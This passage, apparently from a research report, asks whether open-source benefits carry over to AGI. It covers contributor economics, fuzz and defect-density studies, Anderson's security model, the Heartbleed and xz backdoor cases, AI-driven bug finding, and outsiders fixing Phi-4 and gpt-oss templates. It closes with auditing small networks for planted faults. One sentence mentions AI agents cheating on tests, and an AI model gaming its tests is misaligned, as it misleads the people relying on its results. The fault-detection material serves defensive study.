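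2. They estimated the labour needed to write each package from its number of lines, and priced that labour at programmers' wages.
3. Writing every package once would cost about $4.15 billion, which they call the supply-side value.
4. If each company had to write its own copy of every package it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion.

The demand-side figure is about 2,100 times the supply-side one because so many companies use the same code. A package that cost $100,000 to write and has 2,000 corporate users adds $100,000 to the supply-side total and $200 million to the demand-side total. Without the open-source code, many companies would buy a commercial product or do without, so total spending would not reach the demand-side figure of $8.8 trillion.

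For the labour estimate, Hoffmann and colleagues used a version of COCOMO, a standard formula for the cost of software. Open Hub applies a simpler version to Hyperon's MeTTa repository. In its basic form the formula is

effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05

For 30.8 thousand lines of code, the formula gives about 88 months, or seven years, of one person's work, and Open Hub puts the cost at about $400,000. The formula doesn't account for how hard the problem is, so a short program containing a new idea about intelligence would get a low estimate.

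The $8.8 trillion therefore measures how widely people reuse open code, and is weak evidence of how many people help write it. Hoffmann and colleagues found that 5% of developers produced 96% of the demand-side value. An open AGI project could likewise have millions of users and only a small development team.

### Why people contribute, and what it costs to have them

*Why Hackers Do What They Do* (Lakhani and Wolf, 2005) surveyed 684 developers on 287 open-source projects and found that their strongest motive was enjoyment, especially feeling creative. Many also needed the software or wanted to improve their skills. About 40% were paid to take part, so many open-source developers are not strictly volunteers.

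Companies pay staff to work on public code when that work makes their own products more valuable. A chip maker, for instance, sells more chips if popular AI software runs well on them. But adapting the software takes a lot of engineering, and most of that effort is wasted if whoever controls the project later changes its direction.

In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2024) studied how a change of control affected contributions to PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training neural networks. Meta had developed PyTorch as open-source software for years before handing its governance to the non-profit Linux Foundation in September 2022. The code was public both before and after the move, so the change nearly isolated the effect of who governed the project. Afterwards, Meta contributed less and outside companies contributed more. The increase came from chip makers, while companies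 that mainly used PyTorch to build their own applications contributed about as much as before. Chip makers had more to lose from Meta's control than these users, who could already take what they needed.

This evidence comes from one project during a turbulent period. ChatGPT appeared two months after the handover and increased demand for AI chips, and Meta announced 11,000 job cuts the same month. The cuts may explain some of the drop in Meta's contributions. The result is still relevant to open-weight models, whose makers generally make all the decisions themselves. A company has less reason to assign engineers to a shared model if a competitor can change the model's direction or stop releasing it.

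Most projects never attract enough contributors for governance to matter. Open Hub reports that more than half of the active projects it tracks have a single developer. Newcomers have to find a project, get it running and understand the code before they can improve anything, and their work on an obscure program will probably benefit nobody else. Popular projects offer them more users, more help and more reputation for the same effort, so they attract still more people. Raymond, whose account of Linux gave early advocates their main example, thought a project needs a running program that convinces people it could become good before it can attract a community. OpenCog had a book-length design and a roadmap but, by Goertzel's account, lacked a convincing demonstration.

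Newcomers also take up the time of people who already know the code and must answer their questions, review their changes and reject work that doesn't fit. OpenCog's "summer sized chunks" took up less of that time because a student could finish one without understanding the whole system. Work on the interactions between an AGI design's components is harder to divide this way, and OpenCog's designers expected general intelligence to come from those interactions.

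### AI agents write code that maintainers must check

Coding tools have made contributions much easier to write, but not equally easier to review. In *AI-assisted Programming May Decrease the Productivity of Experienced Developers by Increasing Maintenance Burden*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied open-source projects before and after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Projects produced more code, and most of the increase came from less experienced contributors. The experienced core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. Early Copilot only completed a programmer's lines, but agents can now write and submit a whole change, so the balance between writing and reviewing may have shifted a good deal.

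Outside submissions save a maintainer time only if enough of them are good. Suppose, for illustration, that a submission takes an hour to review and a good one saves five hours of work. Reviewing saves time overall as long as more than one submission in five is good. If only one in ten is good, ten submissions take ten hours to review and save five, so the maintainer would be better off not accepting submissions.

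Curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast number of devices, used to pay outsiders who found security flaws. In *The End of the curl bug-bounty*, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), wrote that more than 15% of reports had once described real vulnerabilities, but that fewer than 5% did from 2025, as the project received large numbers of worthless AI-written reports. He ended the payments in January 2026. The same month, the drawing library tldraw began automatically closing all pull requests from outsiders, though its source code remains public.

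Better models have improved the reports but haven't reduced the work of handling them. By April 2026 Stenberg said he was getting fewer worthless reports and many good ones, which took him hours a day. Willy Tarreau, a Linux developer, said that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. Most were now correct, and the team had brought in more maintainers to cope. Even a good report still needs somebody who knows the code well enough to judge the fix.

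Agents may also weaken developers' reasons for publishing software. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) model this effect in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*. Many maintainers earn money or reputation when people visit their sites, read their documentation and report bugs. If an agent picks and installs the packages, people use more open-source code but deal less with the developers who wrote it. In the model, developers who depend on that contact then share fewer projects. Maintainers whose employers pay them are less exposed to this effect.

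Goertzel thinks AI agents could make up for the volunteers that OpenCog never found. At the AGI-26 conference, he met many people who were asking groups of agents to turn stacks of research papers into an AGI. He thinks combining dozens of untested components at once is hopeless. He suggests that many groups each run agents on their own fork, add mechanisms one at a time and borrow whatever works in other forks. People would mostly answer questions when the agents got stuck. He calls the expected acceleration a hypothesis and lists ways it could fail, for example if the tests are too expensive or too easy to cheat.

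If the method works, both open and closed projects will need fewer recruits. A private team could take the public code, run the same loop with its own agents and keep the improvements to itself. Attracting programmers would then be a smaller advantage of openness than it seemed in 2008, and being able to pay for the agents' computation would matter more.

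## Is open-source software more robust than closed software?

In most direct comparisons, open-source programs have crashed less often than closed ones or contained slightly fewer coding mistakes. But these comparisons are old and offer little evidence that openness protects a program from attackers. Advocates of open AGI expect public review to catch dangerous flaws as well as ordinary bugs, so their case depends on openness improving both reliability and security.

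A robust program keeps working when it encounters something its programmers didn't expect, such as a damaged file. Security is harder to achieve, because an attacker deliberately searches for the input that does the most harm. A program can do well on either robustness or security and badly on the other.

### Feeding programs random input

In 1988 Barton Miller and his students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison began testing Unix, a family of operating systems, by feeding random characters to its programs. They called the method fuzz testing and counted a program as failing if it crashed or hung. In their first study, from 1990, 25–33% of the utilities (small standard programs for jobs such as sorting text and compiling code) failed on each system.

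Five years later, *Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) repeated the tests on more than 80 utilities. It compared seven commercial versions of Unix with two free collections, Linux and the Free Software Foundation's GNU utilities.

| System | Utilities tested | Crashed or hung | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NEXTSTEP (NeXT) | 75 | 32 | 43% |
| SunOS (Sun) | 80 | 18 | 23% |
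| Solaris (Sun) | 70 | 16 | 23% |
| Ultrix (DEC) | 80 | 17 | 21% |
| AIX (IBM) | 74 | 15 | 20% |
| HP-UX (Hewlett-Packard) | 74 | 13 | 18% |
| IRIX (Silicon Graphics) | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| Linux | 55 | 5 | 9% |
| GNU | 47 | 3 | 6% |

The commercial systems had an average failure rate of 23%. They also did worse on the utilities that GNU or Linux offered too, so the free systems' lower failure rates weren't just a result of leaving out the most fragile programs. However, the counts are small enough that two more failures would have raised GNU's rate to 11%. Linux systems also include many GNU programs, so the two lowest figures are not independent.

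Miller and colleagues offered several explanations. Large companies had to support more customers, machines and old versions. The GNU programmers were skilled and worked for fun, and many of their users could find and fix bugs themselves because they had the source code. A GNU user could also write to a named person, who typically answered, whereas a company might take a year to release a fix. They could not separate these causes, and only some of them depend on public code. Still, many of the bugs they had reported in 1990 were present in the 1995 releases, which supports the claim that companies were slow to fix bugs.

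The Wisconsin group later tested Windows in 2000 and macOS in 2006. Both were noticeably less reliable than the Unix systems by the group's measure, although only 7% of the macOS command-line utilities failed.

*The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (Miller, Zhang and Heymann, 2020) reports the most recent round of fuzz testing, in which 9 of 74 utilities failed on Linux (12%), 12 of 76 on macOS (16%) and 15 of 78 on FreeBSD (19%). Linux and FreeBSD are both open source, so open systems had both the lowest and the highest failure rates.

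The macOS figure is a poor measure of closed software because Apple based macOS partly on FreeBSD and ships many open-source utilities with it. The researchers obtained the source code of every utility that failed. The three rates therefore reflect how well three organisations chose, updated and tested code that was mostly public. For example, macOS still included an old version of flex, a tool for building compilers, with a bug that flex's developers had fixed in a later release.

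The failure rate for Linux utilities was 12% in the 2020 study, up from 9% in 1995, but the newer tests were harsher. They used inputs of up to about 100 million characters, compared with at most 100 kilobytes in the earlier studies. Three of the nine Linux failures in 2020 occurred only with inputs above the old limit. Without them the rate would be 8%, so the reliability of Linux utilities had probably changed little in 25 years.

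The age of the bugs is more troubling for Linus's law. Miller and colleagues traced the faults in four utilities to mistakes made in 1994, and faults in others to mistakes from 1997 and 1998. Anyone could have read that code for more than two decades, and the fuzz tools were also public. The researchers thought that running these simple tests regularly would have caught such bugs much earlier.

Random input is good at finding places where a program doesn't check its input carefully enough. In 1995 the most common fault was copying text into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it fitted. But the testers looked only for crashes and hangs, so a program that gave wrong answers, or let any user read everyone's files, would pass as long as it kept running. Random input also tends to test only the first layer of a program that expects structured data. When the group sent random data to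 graphical programs, it mostly tested the code that reads incoming messages. Random but valid mouse clicks and key presses reached further into the programs and exposed more bugs.

### Defects per thousand lines

Static analysis tools find a different set of mistakes. They check source code without running it and flag suspicious patterns, such as memory that a program never releases. Coverity, which sells such a tool, compared open-source and proprietary code by defect density, the number of defects per 1,000 lines.

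| Year | Open source | Proprietary | Code compared (open, proprietary) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 68 million and 381 million lines |
| 2013 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 252 million and 684 million lines, C and C++ |
| 2014 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 500 million and 9.1 billion lines, C, C++, Java and C# |

Coverity (2013) found no real difference between the two kinds of code in the first of these years, and Coverity (2014) reported that open source had become better than closed source. Open source looks slightly worse in 2014 only because that year's figure covers more programming languages. *Coverity Scan Open Source Report 2014* (2015), published by Synopsys after it bought Coverity, gives 0.66 for 2013 with those languages included, so open-source code had improved. The sample sizes for 2013 come from Linux Magazine's *Coverity*.

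The 2012 results also varied with the size of the project, according to SecurityWeek:

| Lines of code | Open source | Proprietary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 100,000 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 100,000 to 499,999 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 500,000 to 1 million | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Over 1 million | 0.75 | 0.66 |

Open source had a lower defect density than closed software at every size except the largest. Coverity suggested that companies bring in formal testing once a product becomes big and visible, while developers on a growing open project become reluctant to change one part for fear of breaking another. Closed software's advantage at the largest size would be bad news for an open AGI project with millions of lines of code, but it lasted only a year. In 2013, with a much larger sample, open source had the lower density at every size.

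We can't infer much about software in general from either result, because the developers and companies chose to take part. Open-source developers had to register for Coverity's free scans, and those who did probably cared more than average about quality. The proprietary code belonged to customers who cared enough to pay for a testing tool. The 2014 report then kept only the most active projects. Synopsys gave a margin of 0.09 either way for its averages, so the 2014 gap of 0.15 is probably more than chance, but that margin doesn't correct for who chose to take part.

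The vendor also had a commercial interest in promoting its scanner. Defect density falls when developers fix what the scanner reports, so a low figure partly reflects how diligently they use it. For example, *One year of Coverity work* (Corbet, 2014) describes how the Linux kernel's density fell from 0.68 to 0.53 over six versions as Dave Jones, a kernel developer, spent a year working through Coverity's reports. Jones thought that only a small minority of the reports were serious bugs. The largest category was dead code, which the program can never reach. He said that a fuzz tester called Trinity had found more security problems than Coverity had.

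On security, however, commercial software did better in the same 2014 data. Synopsys' *Coverity Scan Open Source Report Shows Commercial Code Is More Compliant* (2015) counted defects in Java programs that fell under the OWASP Top 10, a list of the most critical security weaknesses in web applications. Open-source projects had 8.61 such defects per 100,000 lines and commercial ones had 0.56, a fifteenfold difference. Synopsys thought that commercial developers might be fixing these weaknesses faster because company policies and industry standards required it. The comparison covered only 84 open and 86 commercial projects, and it left out any project with no defects of this type.

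A 2015 study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, suggests why the two measures can give different results. Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan examined 374,686 bugs and 703 vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. The files with the most bugs per line were not the files with the most vulnerabilities per line. An AGI project could therefore lower its defect density for years without making the system much harder to attack.

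### When openness should make no difference

People who defend closed software often argue that publishing the source helps attackers find flaws, while their opponents say that it helps defenders fix them. Both are right. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, argues that under ideal conditions the two effects cancel out exactly. Ross Anderson was a security researcher at Cambridge, and he built the argument on models of how software becomes more reliable as people test it:

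1. Give each bug a rate ε, the chance that an hour of testing exposes it. Testers fix whatever they find, so after *t* hours a bug is still there with probability e^(−εt).
2. Testing removes the common bugs first and leaves many rare ones. In the long run, the number of bugs with rates between ε and ε + dε is about (K/ε)dε before the factor in step 1 applies. K is a constant that depends on the initial quality of the code.
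3. The failure rate is the sum of the rates of the surviving bugs: ∫ ε × (K/ε) × e^(−εt) dε = K/t. Doubling the testing halves the failure rate.
4. Now hide the source code, so that every bug becomes λ times harder to find. Each rate falls to ε/λ, for testers and attackers alike.
5. The failure rate is then ∫ (ε/λ) × (K/ε) × e^(−εt/λ) dε = (K/λ) × (λ/t) = K/t, the same as before.

The sum in the main text of Anderson's paper leaves out the first ε in step 3, but his appendix includes it.

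Suppose that K is 10, testers spend 10,000 hours on the system, and λ is 5, the top of a range that Anderson quotes for mature software. With public code, the failure rate is 10/10,000 per hour, so an attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find a flaw. With secret code, 10,000 hours of testing achieve only as much as 2,000 hours with the source. An attacker with the source would then need about 200 hours to find a flaw, but an attacker without it takes five times as long, which is again about 1,000 hours.

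In this model, secrecy makes the surviving bugs λ times more dangerous when someone has the source, mainly because more of the easily found ones survive. The number of extra bugs is K × ln λ, or about 16 in this example. People sometimes say that secrecy leaves λ times as many bugs, but the model doesn't imply that.

The cancellation depends on testers and attackers having the same access:

| Testers see the source | Attackers see the source | Hours for an attacker to find a flaw |
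| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 1,000 |
| No | No | 1,000 |
| Yes | No | 5,000 |
| No | Yes | 200 |

Anderson argued that a closed company does not gain the advantage of the 5,000-hour case just because its staff can read the code, since they do only a little of the testing. A large product might have dozens of inside testers and tens of thousands of outside ones who work without the source, so the outsiders' effort soon dominates even if λ is as high as 100. The 200-hour case describes a company that relied on such outsiders and then had its source code stolen, the kind of leak Goertzel warned about.

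Anderson did not think that real systems meet the ideal conditions. The model assumes that a system has many independent bugs, that people find them at random, and that developers fix each one immediately. He used it to identify what could tip the balance:

- **Slow repairs.** IBM once fixed bugs in its mainframe systems the eighth time that customers reported them. Most network attacks in the early 2000s used flaws for which a patch already existed.
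- **Quality of the original code.** Programmers may take more care when strangers will read their work, which lowers K. Commercial deadlines may raise it.
- **Effective testing.** Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as Linux, yet each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year. Anderson inferred that Linux was making up the difference through better code or more useful bug reports.
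- **New features.** Each addition brings new bugs, so a product that grows quickly may never become more reliable.
- **Related bugs.** Banks used obscure security processors for about 20 years with little outside attention. After researchers published the first attacks in 2000, many more followed.
- **Reluctant vendors.** In an earlier version of the argument, Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, recalls giving a vendor nine months to fix a flaw. The company spent them arguing over which department was to blame.

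Several of these favour openness, but related bugs do not clearly favour either side. Secrecy delayed both the attacks on the banks' processors and the repairs. Everyone who builds on shared public code, however, may inherit the same flaw, a problem Bostrom raised for AGI.

Very large systems, whether open or closed, have a further weakness. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on its own. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one in about 1,000 hours. Defenders who spend a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that they have already fixed the attacker's bug is roughly one in a thousand. Opening the code to more volunteers helps, but the volunteer community would have to be enormous to offset the attacker's advantage.

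### More developers, more vulnerabilities

Linus's law predicts that files with many people working on them should have fewer lasting flaws. Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested this on the Linux kernel in *Secure Open Source Collaboration* (2009). They counted how many developers had changed each file and checked which files later had vulnerabilities. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times more likely to have a vulnerability.

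In his doctoral dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, Meneely repeated the analysis with more vulnerabilities. It covered 10,454 kernel files that developers had changed in the roughly 16 months before a release. Of the files with nine or more developers, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with about 3% of the rest. In Linux and two other open-source projects, the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark, files with six or more developers were at least four times more likely to be vulnerable.

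These results don't prove that extra developers cause vulnerabilities. Vulnerable kernel files had an average of 14.2 changes, against 4.0 for other files, so the crowded files were also the busiest. They may have contained the most complicated or important code. Important files probably also attract more people looking for flaws, and the study could count only flaws that somebody had found. Most vulnerabilities were outside the crowded files, which made up just 9.5% of the vulnerable ones.

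One of the 2009 findings supports Linus's law. Files were more likely to be vulnerable if they had been worked on by separate groups of developers who didn't otherwise work together. Meneely and Williams thought this suggested that the groups would have benefited from sharing their perspectives. If so, the added risk may come more from poor coordination than from the number of developers.

Counting the people who change a file is also an indirect test, because Raymond's law is mainly about people who look for bugs. In a 2014 study, Meneely and seven colleagues tested the law more directly by examining 159,254 code reviews in Chromium. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to contain vulnerabilities that the reviews had missed, even after the researchers allowed for file size. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had worked on fixing vulnerabilities before.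 The reviewers' experience seems to have mattered more than their number.

Newcomers may also add risk when they write code. Meneely and another group of colleagues traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to the 124 changes that caused them. A change was twice as likely to have caused one of these vulnerabilities if its author was new to that code. An open AGI project that recruited thousands of contributors would therefore need enough experienced reviewers to check their work, and the previous section showed that such people are scarce.

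### Neglect and hostile contributors

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source library that encrypted connections for much of the web. The flaw let attackers read private data from a server's memory. The faulty code had been public for about two years.

OpenSSL was extremely popular but had few maintainers. Tim Hudson, one of its founders, told Synopsys that the publicity had shown how "under-resourced" the project was. He said that reviewing a large body of code isn't exciting and doesn't attract the "infinite internet eyeballs" that people imagine. Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, similarly said of the serious flaws then turning up in open-source code that "in these cases the eyeballs weren't really looking," according to Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015).

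OpenSSL's public code made it easier for outsiders to help, but they did so only after a disaster. Donations and a Linux Foundation programme then paid for four people to work on the project full time, more volunteers were recruited, and the foundation sponsored an independent audit. The team also began using Coverity's scanner regularly and fixed 302 of the defects it found.

Heartbleed was an accident, but ten years later a contributor using the name Jia Tan deliberately planted a flaw in xz, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Jia Tan had spent more than two years sending in useful work and winning the trust of the project's overstretched maintainer. After becoming a co-maintainer, Jia Tan released two versions in early 2024 that contained a backdoor, a secret way into other people's machines.

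Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in XZ Utils in March 2024. He was running performance tests and noticed that remote logins were using more processing power than they should. He found the cause and reported it on a public mailing list. By then the compromised versions had reached mainly test releases of Linux, so few ordinary users were exposed.

Both sides can use this case. Someone outside the xz project traced the backdoor within weeks, which would have been much harder with a closed program. But he found it through an odd delay in a performance test, and no reviewer had caught it beforehand. Anderson's model doesn't cover such an attack, since it assumes that bugs are accidents that people find at random. A company that makes closed software can also hire a saboteur, but it at least knows whom it employs, while the maintainers of a volunteer project often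 know a contributor only by a name and a record of good work.

AGI projects would inherit these problems because they depend on ordinary open-source libraries such as PyTorch. In April 2025 PyTorch's maintainers disclosed that loading a model file could let an attacker run code on the user's machine, even with the setting meant to prevent this turned on. They had already fixed the flaw in a newer version, but users who had not updated were still exposed. A project that downloads models from strangers has to trust the software that opens them.

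### AI bug-finding and machine-checked proofs

Heartbleed lasted because few qualified people wanted to read the code. AI models can read any amount of it, and by 2026 they were good enough at security work to change who can search for flaws. One sign of this is the rise in correct reports to the Linux kernel's security list, which left its maintainers with more work.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software first. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding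 them was less clear.

In terms of Anderson's model, Glasswing gave defenders extra hours of testing before attackers could use the same tool. This helps only if developers fix the flaws they find and users install the fixes in time. Open projects have some advantage here, because any organisation with a strong model can examine their code without permission. Attackers with a similar model can examine it too, and as soon as a fix is published, they can use it to locate the flaw.

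AI may help closed developers more than Anderson would have expected. He thought a company's own testers were too few to matter for long compared with its many outside users. A company can now run thousands of AI agents on its own source code, which brings it closer to the 5,000-hour case in the table above. It would lose much of this advantage if attackers' models became as good at analysing programs without the source code as with it, since λ would then fall towards 1. No comparison of open and closed software has yet measured which effect is larger.

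Any kind of testing can miss a flaw, whereas formal verification uses a mathematical proof to rule out a whole class of flaws. A programmer states exactly what a program must never do, and a proof shows that it never does it. A second program, the proof checker, confirms every step. The method used to take far too much labor for most software. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating-system kernel.

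In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false. Anthropic (2026) describes the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. One set of proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The Wisconsin fuzz tests had looked for such crashes since 1988 but could only sample the possible inputs.

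The proofs also cover only the stated property, up to the stated input size, which is narrower than showing that the library is secure. Someone has to decide whether those were the right things to prove, and public code helps with this. With an open library, outsiders can do the checking Hibbard had in mind by reading the code and the property and running the checker themselves. Customers of a closed product would have to trust the company's claim that the proof matched the program they had bought.

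Programmers can specify exactly what counts as a memory error. Yudkowsky wanted a proof that an AI would stay friendly to humans, but nobody has defined that property precisely enough for a proof checker to use.

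## Do the robustness benefits carry over from code to trained models?

The robustness benefits carry over to the ordinary code and settings that surround a model, where outsiders have corrected several serious errors. There is much less evidence that public scrutiny makes the trained model more reliable. This matters for AGI because the weights determine most of the behaviour that people worry about in a system built around a large language model.

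### Why reading weights is unlike reading code

Heartbleed came from a missing check in one part of OpenSSL. A programmer could point to the faulty lines, add the check and explain why the new version was safe. A model that flatters its users has no equivalent lines to fix, because each word it produces depends on a vast number of weights, most of which also contribute to unrelated answers.

A weight doesn't have a fixed meaning. Some of the small networks in *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) have eight hidden units, which do the intermediate calculations between input and output. Swapping two units along with their connections moves many weights but leaves every output the same. Reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of one of these units doesn't change the outputs either. Eight units have 40,320 possible orders and 256 combinations of signs, so more than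 ten million sets of weights compute exactly the same function. Programmers can rearrange source code too, but they give its parts names and purposes, which training doesn't do for weights.

| | Bug in ordinary code | Fault in a trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location | Usually a few lines | Usually spread over many weights |
| How people find it | Reading the code and testing it | Mostly running the model |
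| Usual repair | Edit the lines and rebuild | Fine-tune or retrain, or occasionally edit weights directly |
| Checking the repair | Rerun the tests | Test many kinds of behaviour, since any of them may have changed |
| Reaching users | An update, often automatic | Each user must replace their copy and may have to repeat their own fine-tuning |

A released model also comes with ordinary files, including a tokenizer, which splits text into words or pieces of words called tokens, and a chat template, which puts a conversation into the format used in training. Errors in these files are much like bugs in code, but they can make a good model seem less capable than it is.

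### The case against the software analogy

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argue that we shouldn't expect the benefits of open-source software to carry over smoothly to advanced AI. They ask whether publishing a system helps attackers or defenders more:

1. Attackers can often find software flaws on their own, so publishing the source gives them little extra. Publishing a model tells them much more about its weaknesses and makes these easier to exploit.
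2. Developers can usually fix a software flaw quickly and completely. They find it harder to trace a failure in a model, because nobody understands well how advanced models work inside, and their fixes tend to be imperfect.
3. Software updates spread easily, often automatically. Nobody can make people replace a model they have downloaded, and some will prefer the old one because a safety update often removes something it could do.
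4. Openness is therefore more likely to favour attackers with AI than with software.

They call this conclusion tentative and still expect outsiders to help. They think openness is most useful for exploring complex safety problems, such as abilities that appear unexpectedly, and less useful for self-contained bugs, because developers can fix these cheaply themselves and pay outsiders to report them.

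Seger and colleagues are a little too optimistic about open-source software. The Wisconsin fuzz tests found mistakes that had been in public code since 1994, and Seger and colleagues themselves note that users often fail to install patches. So the difference between code and models is partly one of degree.

### How outsiders corrected Phi-4

Phi-4 is an open-weight Microsoft model with 14 billion weights. In *Phi-4 Finetuning + Bug Fixes* (10 January 2025), Daniel and Michael Han, who make the fine-tuning software Unsloth, described several errors in the files that came with the model.

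Language models use special markers to show where a piece of text ends. Phi-4's settings listed the end-of-document marker as the one to expect, but the model normally ended its turn in a conversation with a different one, so stray markers appeared in its answers. Willison wrote in *Phi-4 Bug Fixes by Unsloth* that this explained odd text he had seen while trying the model.

The same mistake caused trouble in fine-tuning. Training programs pad short examples so that all examples are the same length, and ignore the padding when they score the model. Phi-4 used its end marker as padding, so the program ignored the real end markers too, and a fine-tuned model could fail to learn when to stop. The Hans replaced the padding with a marker that Microsoft had never used in training, and also corrected the chat template.

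Microsoft discussed the changes publicly on Phi-4's model page, in *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*. An employee said the team was running extra tests to make sure Phi-4 lost no ability. One user asked whether a new end marker might make the model stop too early or write nonsense. The employee replied that Phi-4 had seen the old marker in its early training, so such problems were possible and the team was testing for them. Microsoft then merged the fixes into the official release.

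The repair introduced a new fault. By July 2026 another user had reported on Microsoft's page for Phi-4 that the model sometimes gave a correct answer and then carried on with unrelated text until it reached the length limit. Under the new settings, software stopped only at the turn marker, but Phi-4 still ended many short answers with the old marker. After correctly naming the capital of France, it gave the old marker a probability of 72% and the turn marker 27%. The user found the cause by running the model and proposed changing one settings file so that software would stop at either marker. Reading that file wouldn't have revealed the problem, because whether the settings are right depends on what the weights do.

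Phi-4 also supports the concern that fixes don't reach everyone. A user complained in *Request to fix bugs quicker next time* that Microsoft had taken almost a month to fix the bugs, and that many people now had a faulty copy they would probably never update. People had repackaged the model to run on home computers, and each of these versions needed its own correction. When eleius, in *Update*, asked the maker of one version about the fixes, that version already included all of them except the new padding marker. Anyone who had already fine-tuned the model with the wrong padding would probably need to train it again.

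It is harder to say how much the fixes improved Phi-4's answers. Unsloth pointed to users' reports and to leaderboard scores that matched or beat the official model's. But the version on the leaderboard had also been converted to a different architecture, so those scores don't isolate the effect of the fixes.

### Errors in Gemma and gpt-oss

Outsiders have found similar errors in other companies' models. AI Engineer's account of a 2024 talk by Daniel Han describes one in the software for running Google's Gemma. The model was meant to use an approximate version of GELU, a mathematical function applied inside the network, but the software used the exact version. For an input of 1, the exact function gives 0.8413 and the approximation 0.8412. Such differences can add up over many layers. Han also reported that Phi-3, an earlier Microsoft model, had a setting of 2,047 that should have been 2,048.

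An outsider proposed a larger correction on OpenAI's page for gpt-oss-20b. This model sorts its output into channels, one of which is for calls to tools such as a search engine. The chat template included that channel even when a request included no tools. Removing it in those cases raised the score on simple Python tasks from 1.8% to 36.6%, and on simple real-world requests from 3.1% to 36.7%. These figures are the proposer's and come from one benchmark. The only score that fell, from 99.9% to 93.8%, was on a test that rewards a model for not acting, where the faulty version had scored almost perfectly by failing to produce anything. Unsloth found further errors in the gpt-oss template, including one that labelled some of the model's reasoning as its final answer.

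These cases suggest that Seger and colleagues underrated openness as a way to fix self-contained bugs. Bug bounties would have been a poor substitute, because the Hans needed the files to see what was wrong, and people could use their corrected version before Microsoft acted. But open release also creates some of these errors, because people run an open model with many programs that others wrote, while a company that keeps its model closed runs it on software it has chosen and tested.

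### Finding a fault inside the weights

Liu and Yang tested whether having the weights helps an auditor understand a model. They trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage, and planted an artificial pattern in most of the networks. In some, for example, the risk rose only when two laboratory values were both high. GPT-6 Astra then had to describe what each network had learned.

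With the weights in its prompt and no tools, Astra recovered the pattern in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it recovered the two-value pattern in one of three runs. When it could run calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did just as well when it could only query a network for predictions and saw none of the weights.

*Weight Oracles* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by training a 3-billion-weight language model to read small networks. The model could not learn to do several multiplications in sequence, with the steps between them. The paper identifies this, rather than access to the weights, as the bottleneck.

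If access to the weights adds so little to the search for faults, outside auditors could do much of their work on a closed model. Publishing weights might also help attackers find flaws less than Seger and colleagues feared, though it would still let them alter the model. Both inferences are uncertain for large models. Liu and Yang's networks took at most 20 numbers as input, so an auditor could try a wide range of cases. A language model accepts too many possible prompts to test them all, and a fault that only a rare prompt triggers may be easier to find with access to the weights.

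Developers may be able to build models that are easier to read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines models whose training leaves most weights at zero. One neuron in such a model had 86 nonzero input weights. Six made it respond to verbs of speech such as "whispered", and three others suppressed it after words such as "thought" and "believed". When the researchers scored weights the same way in Pythia, an ordinary open model, most differences between scores were sampling noise.

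Even a readable model may not reveal where a fault came from. One of Liu and Yang's networks learned from records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, so it underestimated their risk. With a calculator, Astra identified the affected group in all six runs. But no one can tell from the weights whether these women really were at lower risk or the records were wrong. Finding out requires checking the training data, which most open-weight releases leave out.

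*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports another limit of this kind. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small text models and asked which language each had been trained on. Claude answered English in all 15 runs, although one model had been trained on Python code and another on romanized Japanese. The Olmo researchers described by the Open Source Initiative had the training data, so they didn't need to infer its contents from the weights.

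### Repairing behaviour without retraining

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, tends to get stuck while reasoning, as its own documentation warns. When Kundu tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, 93.3% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, usually because the model repeated itself. Every answer it finished was correct, but it finished so few that it scored only 6.7%.

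In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to improve the model without retraining it. Kundu repeated the experiment with Claude, which could test its edits on up to 50 batches of 64 practice problems.

| | Takehi and colleagues | Kundu, 50-batch run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights changed | 131,072 (0.016%) | 6,144 (0.0008%) |
| Main location | Two middle layers | Final output stage |
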